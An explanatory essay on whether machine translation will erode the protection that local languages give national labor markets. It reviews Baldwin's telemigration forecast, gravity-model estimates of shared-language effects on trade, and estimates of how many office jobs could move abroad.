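# Will machine translation end the protection that language gives national labor markets?

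## How language protects workers, and from whom

Jobs that involve reading, writing or talking to people usually require the local language, and outside the English-speaking countries few foreigners know it well enough to do them. A Danish insurer that needs someone to answer customers' letters has to hire a person who writes Danish. Nearly all such people live in Denmark and expect Danish pay. Language protection is the advantage in jobs or pay that local workers have because foreign competitors cannot work in the local language. It affects foreign labor much as a tariff affects foreign goods, though no government set it up. Machine translation of text or speech could weaken this protection, because someone who knows no Danish might then be able to answer the letters.

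A language protects workers less when more outsiders speak it. English gives little protection. In the 2018 column *Machine learning is tearing down language barriers*, republished by the World Economic Forum, the trade economist Richard Baldwin put the number of English speakers at about a billion on a generous estimate. French and Spanish protect workers more than English does, but less than Danish or Japanese, which have few speakers abroad. Workers in France share their language with much of West and North Africa, and workers in Spain share theirs with most of Latin America.

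Economists have argued about the threat for most of a decade, mainly with written text in mind. Speech translation changed in 2026. In October Google (2026) extended live speech translation in Google Meet, its video-meeting service, to 63 languages in any combination, so that each participant hears the others in a language of their choice. In December it began moving the service to a newer model with a delay of under two seconds, according to the Japanese technology site ケータイ Watch in *Google Meetの翻訳も「Gemini 4 Live Translate」へ、待機時間が2秒未満に短縮* (2026). Call centers are getting similar tools. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, now lets a caller and an agent each speak their own language on the same call (Salivio, *Zendesk adds real-time voice translation for contact centres*, 2026). Google Meet still does not translate people who dial in by telephone, and it limits translation to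 90 minutes per meeting on the basic plans and eight hours, a full working day, on the most expensive ones.

### Four kinds of competition

Whether any of this threatens a particular worker depends on who the competitor is.

Some competitors are foreign workers who stay abroad. Offshoring means moving work to people in another country, who send back the product or service. Baldwin uses the word telemigration for working remotely for employers or clients in another country. *Telemigration and Development*, by Baldwin and Dingel, describes it as "working from home when home is abroad". Language differences add costs for employers who hire this way, such as bilingual supervisors, translated documents and business lost when customers hang up.

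Other foreign workers immigrate. They often earn close to the local wage, so employers worry about how much less an immigrant can do without the language. Immigrants also bear much of the burden, through years of study or a job below their training.

Foreign firms that sell in the local language are less obvious competitors to local workers, because they may never hire anyone in the country. If an American software company offers its product, manual and help line in Danish, it can take customers from a Danish rival, whose staff may then lose their jobs.

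Language makes it harder for foreign workers and firms to compete, but it doesn't protect workers from direct automation, in which AI does the task itself with no foreign worker involved, if the AI works well in their language. Danish, for example, is no barrier to an AI system that writes it well. Language still blocks direct automation in some places because AI works badly in the local language. *Lost in translation* (Mazodze, 2026) reported warnings from South African researchers and vendors that imported AI voice agents mishandle the country's accents and languages.

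People often treat these threats as one, partly because the same technology drives several of them. In an interview with Nelson, published as *Globots and telemigrants*, Baldwin distinguished "white-collar robots", software that does office tasks, from telemigrants, who are human and can do any work that doesn't require being in the room. The distinction matters because a rule against sending customer data abroad would help a Danish letter-writer whose job might go to a clerk in Manila with translation software, but not one whose job might go to a model that writes the letters.

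### An invented example

Some made-up numbers show how the pieces fit together. A local worker costs an employer 30 euros an hour, and an equally able worker abroad costs 12. Working across borders brings costs unrelated to language, such as managing people at a distance and complying with two sets of laws. Suppose these multiply the 12 euros by 1.5. Suppose language costs multiply the result by a further 1.8. The foreign worker then really costs

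12 × 1.5 × 1.8 = 32.40 euros an hour,

and the job stays where it is. Now let translation software cut the language factor to 1.1. The cost becomes

12 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 19.80 euros an hour,

and the job is exposed. An AI system that does the same task in the local language for 2 euros undercuts both workers.

| Who does an hour's work | Cost to the employer (euros, invented) |
| --- | --- |
| Local worker | 30.00 |
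| Foreign worker abroad, without translation software | 32.40 |
| Foreign worker abroad, with translation software | 19.80 |
| AI system working in the local language | 2.00 |

In this example, the job stays as long as the language factor is above about 1.67, which is 30 divided by 18. If better software lowers the factor from 1.8 to 1.7, the foreign worker still costs more, at 30.60 euros, and the job stays. A further drop to 1.6 makes the foreign worker cheaper. Wages and barriers differ between jobs, so losses across a whole economy would not come all at once. Still, a few years of improving translation with no visible loss of jobs is fairly weak evidence about the years that follow.

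The software can also lower pay without moving jobs abroad. Before it arrives, the local worker can ask for up to 32.40 euros without giving the employer a reason to look abroad. Afterwards the limit is 19.80 euros. The worker can keep the job by accepting a pay cut of about a third, which a study that counts only jobs would miss.

The 2-euro cost of AI applies only if the system works well in the local language. If a local worker needed 50 minutes to correct each hour's worth of output, the true cost would be 27 euros (25 for the worker and 2 for the system), and the employer would save little. If the system does work well, the fall from 32.40 to 19.80 euros hardly matters, because the employer would choose neither worker. So machine translation matters most for jobs that AI cannot do alone but that a remote foreigner with good translation can. It is unclear how many such jobs there are,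 and the number shrinks as AI improves.

### Baldwin's forecast

The claim that translation will open up service jobs comes mainly from Baldwin. In *Digital technology and telemigration* (2019), a piece for the World Trade Organization's annual report, Baldwin argued that companies trade across borders whenever the gap in costs between countries is larger than the cost of trading. The gap has long been large enough for goods, but mostly not for services, because the provider and the buyer often have to be in the same place. The wage gaps are still enormous, with an economics professor in Zurich earning about 20 times as much as one in Manila.

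Baldwin expected four developments to lower the cost of trading services. Companies that have reorganized to let their own staff work from home can employ foreigners the same way. Online freelancing platforms handle recruitment and payment. Telepresence equipment makes remote colleagues seem closer. Machine translation lets in people whom language had kept out, and Baldwin estimated that it could enable "hundreds of millions of talented, low-cost freelancers" to communicate in "good-enough" English, French or another widely spoken language. They could compete even by doing only part of a job for much less. Baldwin's book *The globotics upheaval* (2019) goes further and predicts that telemigrants will soon include almost every educated person in the world. It also predicts a backlash, which Baldwin calls "shelterism", in which governments shield some service jobs from remote foreigners and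 computers.

The mechanism is sound as far as it goes, but some of the supporting evidence is weaker than the forecast. If professors in Zurich earn 20 times as much as those in Manila, all the other costs of hiring in Manila would have to multiply the salary there by more than 20 to keep the job in Zurich. Language can't account for much of that, since many European universities teach economics in English and many Filipino economists speak it. Something else keeps the job there, perhaps reputation, research networks or the value of having a teacher in the room, and translation software wouldn't change it. Another of Baldwin's examples, a London pub worker who is no more productive than one in Nairobi, has the same problem. The work has to be done in London, so location protects that worker from people abroad, and language matters only against immigrants.

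Baldwin also misreported the one measurement in his 2018 column. He wrote that, by Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate, machine translation had already raised international freelancing by more than 17%. But Brynjolfsson and two colleagues had studied goods that American sellers exported through eBay. Their result applies to foreign firms selling across a language barrier and only indirectly to remote workers, so Baldwin had little direct evidence for his forecast about labor when he made it.

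Baldwin (2024) nevertheless repeated the argument, this time about simultaneous speech translation, and warned English speakers to expect much tougher competition. Frey (2025) argued in *Virtual migration* that generative AI and remote-work platforms together could let workers in poorer countries serve customers in rich ones. However, Baldwin's modeling with Jonathan Dingel in *Telemigration and development* found that telemigration was unlikely to transform most emerging economies.

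Baldwin mainly warned English speakers, but countries with their own language arguably have more to lose. An American copywriter already competes with everyone abroad who writes good English, while a Japanese copywriter competes with hardly anyone abroad, so good translation would remove a bigger barrier for the Japanese copywriter. But foreign freelancers will probably look for work first in the largest market.

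### The comparison with container shipping

In *The 2020s political economy of machine translation* (2022; online December 2021), Weber and Mehandru expected machine translation to do for ideas in the 2020s what the shipping container did for goods in the second half of the twentieth century. Their most useful point for workers is that such technologies lower some costs more than others.

Weber (2020), in an earlier solo draft under the same title, explained this through American railroads. Shipping freight from Chicago to St. Louis was very cheap, shipping it from St. Louis to a small city such as Dubuque cost more, and shipping it between two small cities, Dubuque and Rock Island, was very expensive. The railroads brought the big hubs closer together and left the smaller places relatively further away, and economic activity moved toward the hubs. Weber saw the same pattern in translation,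 which worked very well between English and other common languages but much less well between two rare ones, because they had less training data. One large Google model from 2019 had about 2 billion example sentences for the best-supplied language pairs and about 35,000 for the worst. Most of the world's languages are low-resource, meaning they have little digital text for training AI.

Weber treated poor translation as a disadvantage for speakers of the affected languages, and it is one for a business that wants to sell abroad. A clerk who fears foreign competition may welcome it because it keeps competitors out. Speakers of small languages would then keep their protection longest and gain least from selling their work abroad. Coverage has widened since 2020, as Google's 63 languages for live speech suggest, but a supported language can still get worse translations than English does.

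Weber also argued that when technology lowers one barrier, people raise others. When containers made it cheap to ship American skis to Japan, the Japanese claimed that their snow was different and needed skis of a special length. If new licensing rules, data laws or customers' insistence on local staff raised the non-language factor in the invented example from 1.5 to 2.3, the foreign worker with translation software would cost 30.36 euros and the job would stay after all. Baldwin forecasts the same reaction, which he calls shelterism. Weber worried, too, that users of translation software would think they understood each other better than they did. That is a reason to keep the language factor above 1 even when the software is very good, and to set it higher for jobs in which a misunderstanding could do more harm, as it might in medicine or law.

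Weber described these analogies as a heuristic, and they can't show how large the effects will be. But they give a reason to expect the effects to differ between countries, which researchers can test with data.

### From statistical systems to live speech

The industrial machine translation systems of the late 1960s and 1970s relied on dictionaries and hand-written grammatical rules, as *The Disruptions of Neural Machine Translation* recounts. Statistical systems replaced the rules with probabilities learned from large collections of human translations. By the mid-2010s, companies such as KantanMT let customers build a statistical system from their own past translations in a few hours, according to *Quality expectations of machine translation* (2018). In 2016 Google switched to neural networks, which take in a whole sentence instead of piecing together short phrases. On a scale from 0 to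 6, human judges had given Google Translate 3.6 in 2015, against 5.1 for an average human translator, and the new system scored about 5 on popular language pairs. Baldwin, who reported these scores, credited the jump to translated documents that the United Nations, the EU and the Canadian parliament put online in 2016. Those documents explain at most part of it, because researchers had been training systems on European Parliament proceedings since 2005, and the new method mattered a great deal. Today's general AI models can do many things besides translate, so the product that helps a foreign worker compete for a job may also be able to do the job. Speech translation came last, and older systems waited for a person to finish talking, whereas the model in Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* translates while the person is still speaking and recognizes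 more than 70 languages.

### Measuring the effect of a new translation tool

These improvements arrived on known dates, so economists can look for effects after those dates. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that an event affected with the change in a similar group that it did not. If, in another invented example, translators' pay fell by 8% after a new tool came out while the pay of similar office workers fell by 3%, researchers would attribute the other 5 percentage points to the tool. This assumes that without the tool, pay would have changed by the same percentage in both groups.

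A study that measures an event's effect against a comparison group can go wrong if the event affects that group too. A reply to Baldwin on the economics site VoxEU raised this problem with the eBay study, which found that sales to Latin America grew after eBay introduced better translation. Some of the extra sales may have come at the expense of American exports to other parts of the world. If those other places are the comparison group, the drop in exports there makes the gain look bigger than it was. In labor markets the error can run the other way. If translators who lose their work take office jobs and push down pay there, a study that compares translators with office workers understates the harm to translators.

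## What trade statistics show about shared languages

Customs offices have long recorded what countries sell each other, so economists know more about how language affects trade in goods than about how it affects jobs. Countries that share a language trade more with each other than similar countries that don't. The extra trade gives a rough idea of the size of the barrier that translation software could remove, but part of that trade comes from trust, family ties and common tastes, which software won't supply.

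### The gravity equation

Most estimates come from gravity models, which explain trade between two countries by their economic size and the barriers between them. Mélitz and Toubal, in *Native Language, Spoken Language, Translation and Trade*, use a standard version. With s in place of their symbol β, it is

M_ij = (Y_i × Y_j / Y_w) × (t_ij × p_j / P_i)^(1 − s)

M_ij is the value of country i's imports from country j. Y_i and Y_j are the two countries' incomes, and Y_w is world income. p_j is the price of country j's exports before trade costs. P_i is the general price level in country i, which reflects how expensive the alternatives are. The trade-cost factor, t_ij, equals 1 if selling across the border adds no cost and 1.1 if barriers add 10% to the price. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how readily buyers switch between goods from different countries when prices change. It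 is greater than 1, so the exponent is negative and higher costs mean less trade. If the delivered price rises by 10% and nothing else changes, imports fall by about 32% at s = 5 and by about 49% at s = 8.

Language enters through t_ij. Researchers assume that this factor depends on distance, a common border, past colonial ties and similar things, and also on a variable LANG_ij, which equals 1 if the two countries share a language and 0 if they don't. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

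log M_ij = (terms for country i and country j) + b × LANG_ij + a × log(distance_ij) + (other barriers) + error

Researchers estimate b from data on thousands of country pairs. Because the equation is in logarithms, sharing a language multiplies trade by exp(b). A coefficient of 0.5 therefore means 65% more trade, not 50%.

Mélitz and Toubal let t_ij fall below 1 because a firm may give a discount to customers in a country it feels close to. The equation can't separate such preferences from real costs like a translator's fee, so b combines the two. The country terms also absorb everything about a country that is the same for all its partners, including its general openness to trade, so b only describes how a country divides its trade among partners. The reply to Baldwin on VoxEU compared this with a person who may switch completely to a new bakery near home and still eat no more bread than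 before.

### The average effect as a tariff

*The language effect in international trade* (Egger and Lassmann, 2012) collected 701 estimates from 81 articles. On average, a common official or spoken language increased trade between two countries by 44%.

To judge how high a barrier this implies, it helps to convert it to a tariff equivalent, the import tax that would reduce trade as much. An increase of 44% means that exp(b) = 1.44, so b is about 0.365. In the gravity equation, trade changes with t_ij raised to the power 1 − s. For the lack of a common language to divide trade by exp(b), it has to multiply the trade-cost factor by exp(b/(s − 1)). The tariff equivalent is therefore

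exp(b/(s − 1)) − 1.

At s = 8, the implied extra cost is exp(0.365/7) − 1, or about 5.3%. At s = 5, it is exp(0.365/4) − 1, or about 9.5%. The estimate is much lower at the higher s because, when buyers switch easily, a small extra cost can explain a large loss of trade.

The 44% is somewhat uncertain, because Mélitz and Toubal cite an earlier version of the meta-analysis as reporting a coefficient of 0.44, which would mean 55% more trade and tariff equivalents of 6.5% and 11.6%. Either way, the average barrier looks like a moderate import tax. The average also has the weaknesses of the articles behind it, and many gravity studies record only whether two countries have the same official language.

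### Four ways to share a language

A yes-or-no variable for a shared official language is crude, because in many countries few people speak the official language, and many people who share no official language can talk to each other in English. Mélitz and Toubal replaced it with four language measures for 195 countries and used them to explain trade from 1998 to 2007.

Common official language is the usual yes-or-no variable, defined broadly enough to count French in Algeria, Morocco and Tunisia because governments and media there went on using it after independence. Common spoken language is the probability that two people picked at random, one from each country, can understand each other in some language. If 80% of people in one country and 50% in the other speak English, and they have no other language in common, the value is 0.4. Common native language is the probability that the two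 people have the same mother tongue. Linguistic proximity measures how similar two different mother tongues are, using a list of 40 basic words. Mélitz and Toubal scaled it so that its average is 1.

The table gives the coefficient b for each measure, first with no other language measure in the equation, then with all four together, and then with the number of migrants from the exporting country added.

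| Measure | On its own | All four together | With migrants added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common official language | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Common spoken language | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Common native language | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.13 (could be zero) |
| Linguistic proximity | – | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Each measure has a larger coefficient on its own because it partly stands in for the others, so the coefficients from an equation with all four are more informative. If spoken language still matters after accounting for native language, people must benefit from being able to talk, whether or not they share a background. Any effect of native language that remains after accounting for spoken language probably reflects something like ethnic ties, trust or taste. Mélitz and Toubal interpret the official-language coefficient as the benefit of translation, since governments support translation into and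 out of an official language for people who don't speak it.

The four coefficients add up to about 1.1. Official and spoken language make up two-thirds of that, which fits Mélitz and Toubal's conclusion that at least two-thirds of the effect comes from ease of communication. In principle, translation software could replace that part.

The reply on VoxEU, apparently by Mélitz and Toubal, argued that machine translation could replace only the official-language part, about 30 to 35% of the combined effect of official and spoken language, because spoken language reflects direct conversation. That was reasonable soon after 2018, but software now translates live speech in video meetings. The replaceable part could be closer to two-thirds today, though some buyers will still prefer a supplier they can phone without an interpreter or translation software.

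These studies have no data on translators, so attributing the official-language coefficient to translation is an inference. The coefficient could also partly reflect colonial history, because countries often share an official language when one colonized the other or a third country colonized both. Trade between a former colony and its colonizer is more than four times what it would otherwise be. Mélitz and Toubal control for colonial history, but they use yes-or-no variables that don't capture how strong the ties are, so some of the ties' effect could end up in the official-language coefficient. Still, for goods that trade on organized exchanges, such as wheat and oil, the colonial effect is just as strong and a common official language has no effect. If the coefficient were mostly leftover colonial history, a common official language should also increase trade in these goods.

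Mélitz and Toubal also note that 244 French firms sold to 75 or more countries in 2004, each crossing about 31 language borders by a rough estimate. Such firms can hardly rely on staff who speak every customer's language.

### Which goods need a shared language

A shared language has a larger effect on trade when buyers need to know more about the product. Mélitz and Toubal combined official language, native language and linguistic similarity into one index that runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1. Its coefficient is 1.15 for all trade. By type of product, it is 0.68 for exchange-traded goods, 1.05 for goods bought from price lists, such as standard grades of fertilizer, and 1.24 for differentiated goods like cars and clothes, where the buyer chooses a particular supplier.

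Language affects trade even in goods like oil and wheat, which is a little surprising. Mélitz and Toubal suggest that the reason is disputes, because somebody has to read the contract closely when a shipment arrives late or damaged. A common legal system also increases trade in these goods, but makes no difference for cars and clothes.

Countries with similar languages may trade more because translation is easier or because their people feel closer to each other. Mélitz and Toubal separated the two explanations by looking at distant languages. German is closer to Hindi than to Japanese, which might make translation slightly easier, but few Germans feel more kinship with Indians than with Japanese people for that reason. For exchange-traded goods, closeness mattered even among distant languages, probably because it eases communication. For cars and clothes, only closeness between fairly similar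 languages mattered, which suggests kinship.

Migrants seem to account for most of the kinship effect. Imports are about 1.8% higher when the number of migrants from the exporting country is 10% higher. When Mélitz and Toubal added migrants to the equation, they could no longer distinguish the native-language effect from zero. They attribute 25 to 38% of the total language effect to migrants, but warn that some of this share is still due to language, because people often move to countries whose language they already know. An Algerian importer in Marseille who knows reliable suppliers in Oran has an advantage that a translated catalog doesn't give competitors.

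### Imports on either side of a Swiss language border

Countries that share a language usually have much else in common, so comparing countries can't fully separate the effect of language from that of culture. Egger and Lassmann (2014), in *The Causal Impact of Common Native Language on International Trade*, compared places within Switzerland instead. The country's language borders date to the post-Roman period, and some run through a single canton, the Swiss counterpart of an American state. Villages on both sides of such a border have the same cantonal government and taxes and are about equally far from France, but most people grow up speaking French on one side and German on the other. If the French-speaking villages import more from France, law and institutions can't be the reason.

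The data cover every import that passed through Swiss customs from January 2006 to June 2011, more than 102 million transactions with a median value of 376 Swiss francs. Within 50 kilometers of the French–German language border, French-speaking postcodes bought 29.6% of their imports from France, and German-speaking postcodes bought 6.1%. Part of that gap arises because French-speaking areas tend to be nearer to France. Egger and Lassmann removed this part with a regression discontinuity design. They fitted a smooth curve to import shares by distance from the language border, separately on each side, and measured the jump between the two curves at the border.

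Not everyone on the French side is a native French speaker, so the jump understates the effect of going from no native speakers to 100%. The estimate corrects for this by dividing the jump by the change in the share of native speakers, which is about 66 percentage points near the border. If import shares jumped by 10 points, for example, the full effect would be 10/0.66, or about 15 points.

Egger and Lassmann's preferred estimates use only cantons that a language border divides. In these cantons, sharing a native language with an exporting country raised that country's share of a postcode's imports by 16 percentage points and its share of transactions by 19 points. Postcodes also bought 134 more types of product from that country, but the price and value of each transaction hardly changed. They conclude that a common native language mainly lowers the one-off cost of starting to trade, such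 as finding a supplier, rather than the cost of each further shipment.

They attribute all of this to culture, because people near the border learn both languages at school and use both in daily life, so their ability to communicate should change little from one village to the next. The study therefore partly supports the objection. There is a cultural effect, and the more useful question is how big it is. The effect on import value is a gravity coefficient of 0.25, while an ordinary gravity model with the same data gives 0.97 for a common official language. So about a quarter of the usual estimate reflects native language and the culture that goes with it. For the number of transactions, the share is about 40%. The rest could be ease of communication or other things that the ordinary gravity model leaves out.

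The estimate of one quarter is close to Mélitz and Toubal's figures, in which native language accounts for 0.28 of a total of 1.1. The two studies used very different data and methods, so I give the match some weight.

If border residents speak the neighboring language less well than Egger and Lassmann assume, part of that quarter also comes from easier communication, and culture's share is even smaller.

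Egger and Lassmann's result holds up in most of their checks. They found no jump at arbitrary points away from the language border, and none in imports from the rest of the world. Leaving out postcodes with big customs offices made almost no difference. The effect was larger on the Italian–German border (26 points) than on the French–German one (15 points), possibly because of the Alps, but it was 25 points in the canton of Fribourg, where no mountains follow the border. The evidence is weakest close to the border. Using only postcodes within 10 kilometers, they found no statistically significant effect. In the nearest two kilometers, the French side bought 17.5% of its imports from France and the German side 10.5%, a much smaller gap than a few kilometers further out. People shop and commute across the border, which makes the two sides harder to compare there, and the estimate rose to about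 25 points when the closest postcodes were dropped.

### Languages that people learn

Foreign-language skills are a useful preview of machine translation because both let people communicate without a common mother tongue. Mélitz and Toubal estimate a coefficient of 0.40 on spoken language, which means that trade increases by about 4% when the chance of two random people understanding each other rises from 30% to 40%.

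Mélitz and Toubal also tested whether English does more for trade than other languages, and found that it doesn't. Adding separate measures for English gave no sensible extra effect, and neither did adding them for French, Spanish or Arabic. English helps trade because so many people speak it. The one exception was that countries whose native languages resemble English traded more, which they could not explain.

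People learn the languages of countries they trade with, which would normally make the estimated effect of spoken language on trade too high. Mélitz and Toubal think this learning instead explains why spoken language has a smaller coefficient than native language when each is included in the regression on its own (0.78 against 0.86), but that is doubtful. A simpler explanation is that speaking a second language helps trade less than sharing a native one.

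Egger and Lassmann (2014), in *Cultural Integration and Export Variety Overlap Across Countries*, studied a different outcome, the share of two countries' trade made up of products that each sells to the other, and tried to correct for reverse causation. Native language had the larger effect before the correction, but spoken language did after it. They concluded, in agreement with Mélitz and Toubal, that being able to communicate matters more than cultural closeness.

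If so, translation software should add least where foreign-language skills are already good. Most Danes speak English and can already write to a British supplier, so a Danish firm has less to gain than a Japanese one.

### What a country gains when the barrier falls

Gurevich, Herman and colleagues (2020) built a more detailed index of common language for 67 countries in *One Nation, One Language?*. The coefficient on this index was 0.39, compared with 0.15 for the usual official-language variable, which added nothing when both were in the equation. This weakens the case for treating the official-language coefficient as the effect of translation, since it may only reflect what cruder language measures miss.

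Their results also depend heavily on the statistical method. The 0.39 comes from a method that gives large trade flows more weight. When they used logarithms of trade, as Mélitz and Toubal did, small flows counted as much as large ones and the coefficient rose to 1.23. Language apparently matters much more between countries that trade little. For a question about whole economies, the lower figure is probably the better guide.

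| Estimate | b | Extra trade | Tariff equivalent, s = 8 | Tariff equivalent, s = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Native language at the Swiss border, Egger and Lassmann | 0.25 | 28% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| Average of 701 estimates, Egger and Lassmann | 0.37 | 44% | 5.3% | 9.5% |
| Detailed index, Gurevich and colleagues | 0.39 | 47% | 5.7% | 10.1% |
| Official language on its own, Mélitz and Toubal | 0.51 | 67% | 7.6% | 13.7% |
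| Combined index, Mélitz and Toubal | 1.15 | 217% | 17.9% | 33.4% |

To estimate the gain in income, which none of these figures measures, Gurevich and colleagues simulated a Canada in which everyone in Quebec spoke both English and French. Canada's real GDP rose by 0.9 to 1.2%, depending on whether the simulation included easier communication with other countries. Its exports fell by 1.5 to 2.6% because Canadians traded more with each other and less with foreigners. Real GDP in every other country changed by less than 0.02%.

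The fall in exports supports an argument in the VoxEU reply. If software removed every misunderstanding between German- and French-speaking Swiss, they would buy more from each other, and domestic trade could grow relative to foreign trade. So in countries with several languages, better translation could partly favor local firms over foreign ones. Denmark and Japan have much less domestic trade to gain this way. The simulation covers only two languages in one province, so it is a weak basis for estimating what the world would gain if all language barriers disappeared.

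### Whether the effect has shrunk

If translation software were already taking the place of a common language, the effect of a shared language on trade should be shrinking. A brief search found no gravity study from 2025 or 2026 that tests this. The closest evidence is the eBay study, which covers a single platform.

Mélitz and Toubal's yearly estimates provide a baseline from before neural translation. From 1998 to 2007, the coefficient on their combined language index stayed between 1.04 and 1.23. The standard error for the whole period is about 0.08, which suggests that a new study could easily detect a fall of a third but not a fall of a tenth.

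A convincing test would compare pairs of countries whose languages software translates well with pairs whose languages it translates badly, before and after 2016. Tracking the average coefficient would not be enough, because the spread of English also makes a common official language less valuable.

### From goods to jobs

These numbers all measure shipments of goods, and customs data don't show who lost or gained work. Extra imports may replace a local product or supply a local factory with cheaper parts. The data also leave out remote services, such as a worker in Manila answering a Danish insurer's mail.

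The size of the barrier probably doesn't carry over from goods to office work either. In the invented example of the Danish office job, language costs had to raise the price of a foreign worker by about 67% to keep the job at home. With the largest tariff equivalent in the table, 33%, the foreign worker would cost about 24 euros an hour against 30 for the local one, and the job would already have moved abroad. Either language is a much higher barrier in office work than in goods, or something else keeps such jobs at home. The first explanation seems likely for a letter-writer, because the insurer needs Danish in every sentence, while a shoe buyer needs the seller's language for only a few messages.

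Goods data also treat a common language as working equally in both directions. A Dane and an Indian who both speak English count as able to communicate. That is reasonable when the Dane is buying machine parts, but English isn't enough to get the Indian a job that requires written Danish. Japanese and Korean aren't among Mélitz and Toubal's 42 common languages because too few people speak them in any second country. For Japanese and Korean workers, whom language may protect most, the trade statistics therefore include no foreign country that shares their language.

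## How many jobs trade models predict could move abroad

Economists have used two methods to estimate how many office jobs could move abroad. They first examined which jobs a person abroad could do. Baldwin and Dingel later started from payments for imported services, which makes it possible to estimate how much a shared language matters.

### Blinder's count of American jobs

The best-known count is in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007), by the Princeton economist Alan Blinder, who concluded that people abroad could do 22 to 29% of American jobs, either already or within a decade or two. For each of 817 occupations, Blinder considered whether the worker had to be at a particular place in the United States, as a taxi driver does but a data-entry clerk does not. If the worker could be elsewhere, he considered whether the service would lose much quality when delivered electronically.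 The easiest occupations to move employed about 29 million people, or 22% of the workforce. Adding a more doubtful group, such as sales managers and stock clerks, brought the total to 38 million, or 29%. The count includes factory workers such as welders and machinists.

Blinder relied on personal judgment because Lori Kletzer's mechanical method had given strange results. She treated an occupation as tradable if its workers were concentrated in a few places, which made lawyers and judges 96% tradable and data-entry clerks 7%. Other researchers' estimates ranged from 11 to 38% of jobs. Blinder and Krueger's *Alternative Measures of Offshorability* (2009) later used survey data on individual workers and got roughly 25% with every measure. All these figures count jobs that could move. Blinder expected far fewer to actually move, but didn't estimate how many.

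Neither of Blinder's criteria covers whether anyone abroad speaks the customer's language. This omission is fairly small for the United States, because India and the Philippines have many English speakers. Blinder remarked that more jobs could leave English-speaking countries than others, but his scores don't reflect this. Applying the same criteria in Denmark would give a Danish letter-writer the same score as an American one.

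Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, compared Blinder's scores with what happened over the next decade. Across 414 occupations, the jobs Blinder had ranked as easiest to move abroad grew no faster or slower than the others. Working from home increased most in those jobs. Technology had made the work easier to do away from the office, but American employers mostly gave it to Americans at home. Ozimek wrote the report for Upwork, a freelancing platform that earns money from remote work. The report covers employment but not pay, and an occupation can grow while some of its work goes abroad if demand rises fast enough.

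Even so, the result matters for countries with their own language. Language gave American office workers little protection from Indian competitors, yet the Americans' occupations did not shrink. Something other than language probably kept much of the work in the United States, and it protects Danish workers too.

### Jobs that people can do from home

In *Telemigration and development*, Baldwin and Dingel argued that Blinder's approach leaves out the workers. Whether a Uruguayan political analyst can replace an American one depends on the analyst as well as the job. In their Canadian example, Calgary is more than 3,000 kilometers farther from New York than Quebec is, but an English speaker in Calgary is in effect closer to a New York employer than a French speaker in Quebec is.

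O*NET, a survey of American occupations, rates the importance of various skills from 1 to 5. Command of English scored much higher in jobs that people can do from home than in other jobs. Public relations specialists, who can work from anywhere with an internet connection, had the highest score, at 4.96. So the office jobs that are physically easiest to move abroad are often the ones that language protects best. The ratings describe American workplaces, but Danish is presumably just as important to a public relations specialist in Copenhagen.

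Jobs that people can do from home also tend to depend more on persuasion and on noticing how others react, though not all of them do. Persuasion scores 4.25 for sales engineers but 1.66 for mathematical technicians, and both can work remotely. Translation software would help a sales engineer in Hanoi write to a customer in Seattle, but it would help less with judging what would persuade that customer.

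### Turning imports into jobs

Baldwin and Dingel used trade in "other business services" to estimate how many people already work for foreign customers. This category covers legal, accounting, consulting, advertising, engineering and similar services. They assumed that everything a country pays for these imports goes to foreign workers as wages, and divided the payments by a typical yearly wage to get the number of workers.

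For India, the calculation uses a wage of $2.34 an hour, roughly what an urban male technician earned, and 2,000 hours of work a year, for annual pay of $4,680. In 2019 the EU bought $18.32 billion of these services from India. Dividing that by $4,680 gives 3.91 million Indian jobs. American imports of $11.13 billion give another 2.38 million.

They then estimated how much this trade would grow if it became easier, using the same kind of gravity equation that economists use for goods. In their data on G20 countries from 2005 to 2019, trade in other business services falls by about 0.7% when distance rises by 1%. They imagined cutting the distance between two countries by a quarter, which would put Bangalore about as far from Palo Alto as Taipei is. Multiplying 25% by 0.707 gave them 18% more trade.

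| Country selling the services | Jobs serving the US in 2019 (millions) | Added by the cut in distance | Jobs serving the EU in 2019 (millions) | Added by the cut in distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 2.38 | 0.42 | 3.91 | 0.69 |
| China | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Brazil | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Canada | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Simple multiplication understates the effect of such a large cut. The exact formula is 0.75 raised to the power −0.707, which gives about 23% more trade and raises India's gain from 1.11 million jobs to 1.42 million. Both figures are small next to India's labor force of about half a billion, which is why Baldwin and Dingel doubted that telemigration would transform poorer economies. They deliberately chose a large cut, although the effect of distance was shrinking by less than 1% a year and the change was not statistically significant.

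The job counts are much less reliable than the percentages. A company's bill for foreign consulting also covers offices, managers and profit, and many of the people who do the work earn more than a typical technician. The Reserve Bank of India estimates that India exported $204.7 billion of software and outsourced services in the year to March 2025. Dividing that by $4,680 would give almost 44 million jobs, many times what the industry employs. Using $10,000 a year instead, a figure Baldwin and Dingel use elsewhere in the chapter, reduces the estimate of jobs serving the EU from 3.91 million to 1.83 million.

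Some of the payments may have little to do with anyone's work. According to Eurostat's *EU international trade in other business services* (2026), EU imports of research and development services rose from €75.2 billion in 2018 to €175.7 billion in 2019, and by 2021 they were back near the 2018 level. Eurostat attributes the surge to closer international collaboration. But the extra €100 billion would have paid more than a million researchers at American salaries, and companies seem unlikely to have hired that many people and dropped them two years later. More plausibly, multinationals moved contracts and patents between their subsidiaries. Most of this money probably didn't go to India, but 2019 is Baldwin and Dingel's base year.

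### The same experiment with language

Baldwin and Dingel mentioned that lower language barriers could be treated like shorter distances, but they didn't do the calculation. It needs the coefficient on a shared language for each kind of service, which their tables include.

| Type of service, 2005–2019 | EU and OECD countries | G20 countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All services | 0.205 | 0.431 |
| Finance | 0.226 | 0.558 |
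| IT and telecommunications | 0.000 | 0.384 |
| Other business services | 0.197 | 0.396 |

For other business services, these coefficients mean 22% more trade with a shared language among EU and OECD countries and 49% more among G20 countries. If translation software became as good as a shared language, and trade between India and the EU grew accordingly, India would start from 3.91 million jobs and gain about 0.85 million with the lower coefficient or 1.9 million with the higher one. These numbers, like those in the next table, are new calculations from Baldwin and Dingel's estimates, not results they reported.

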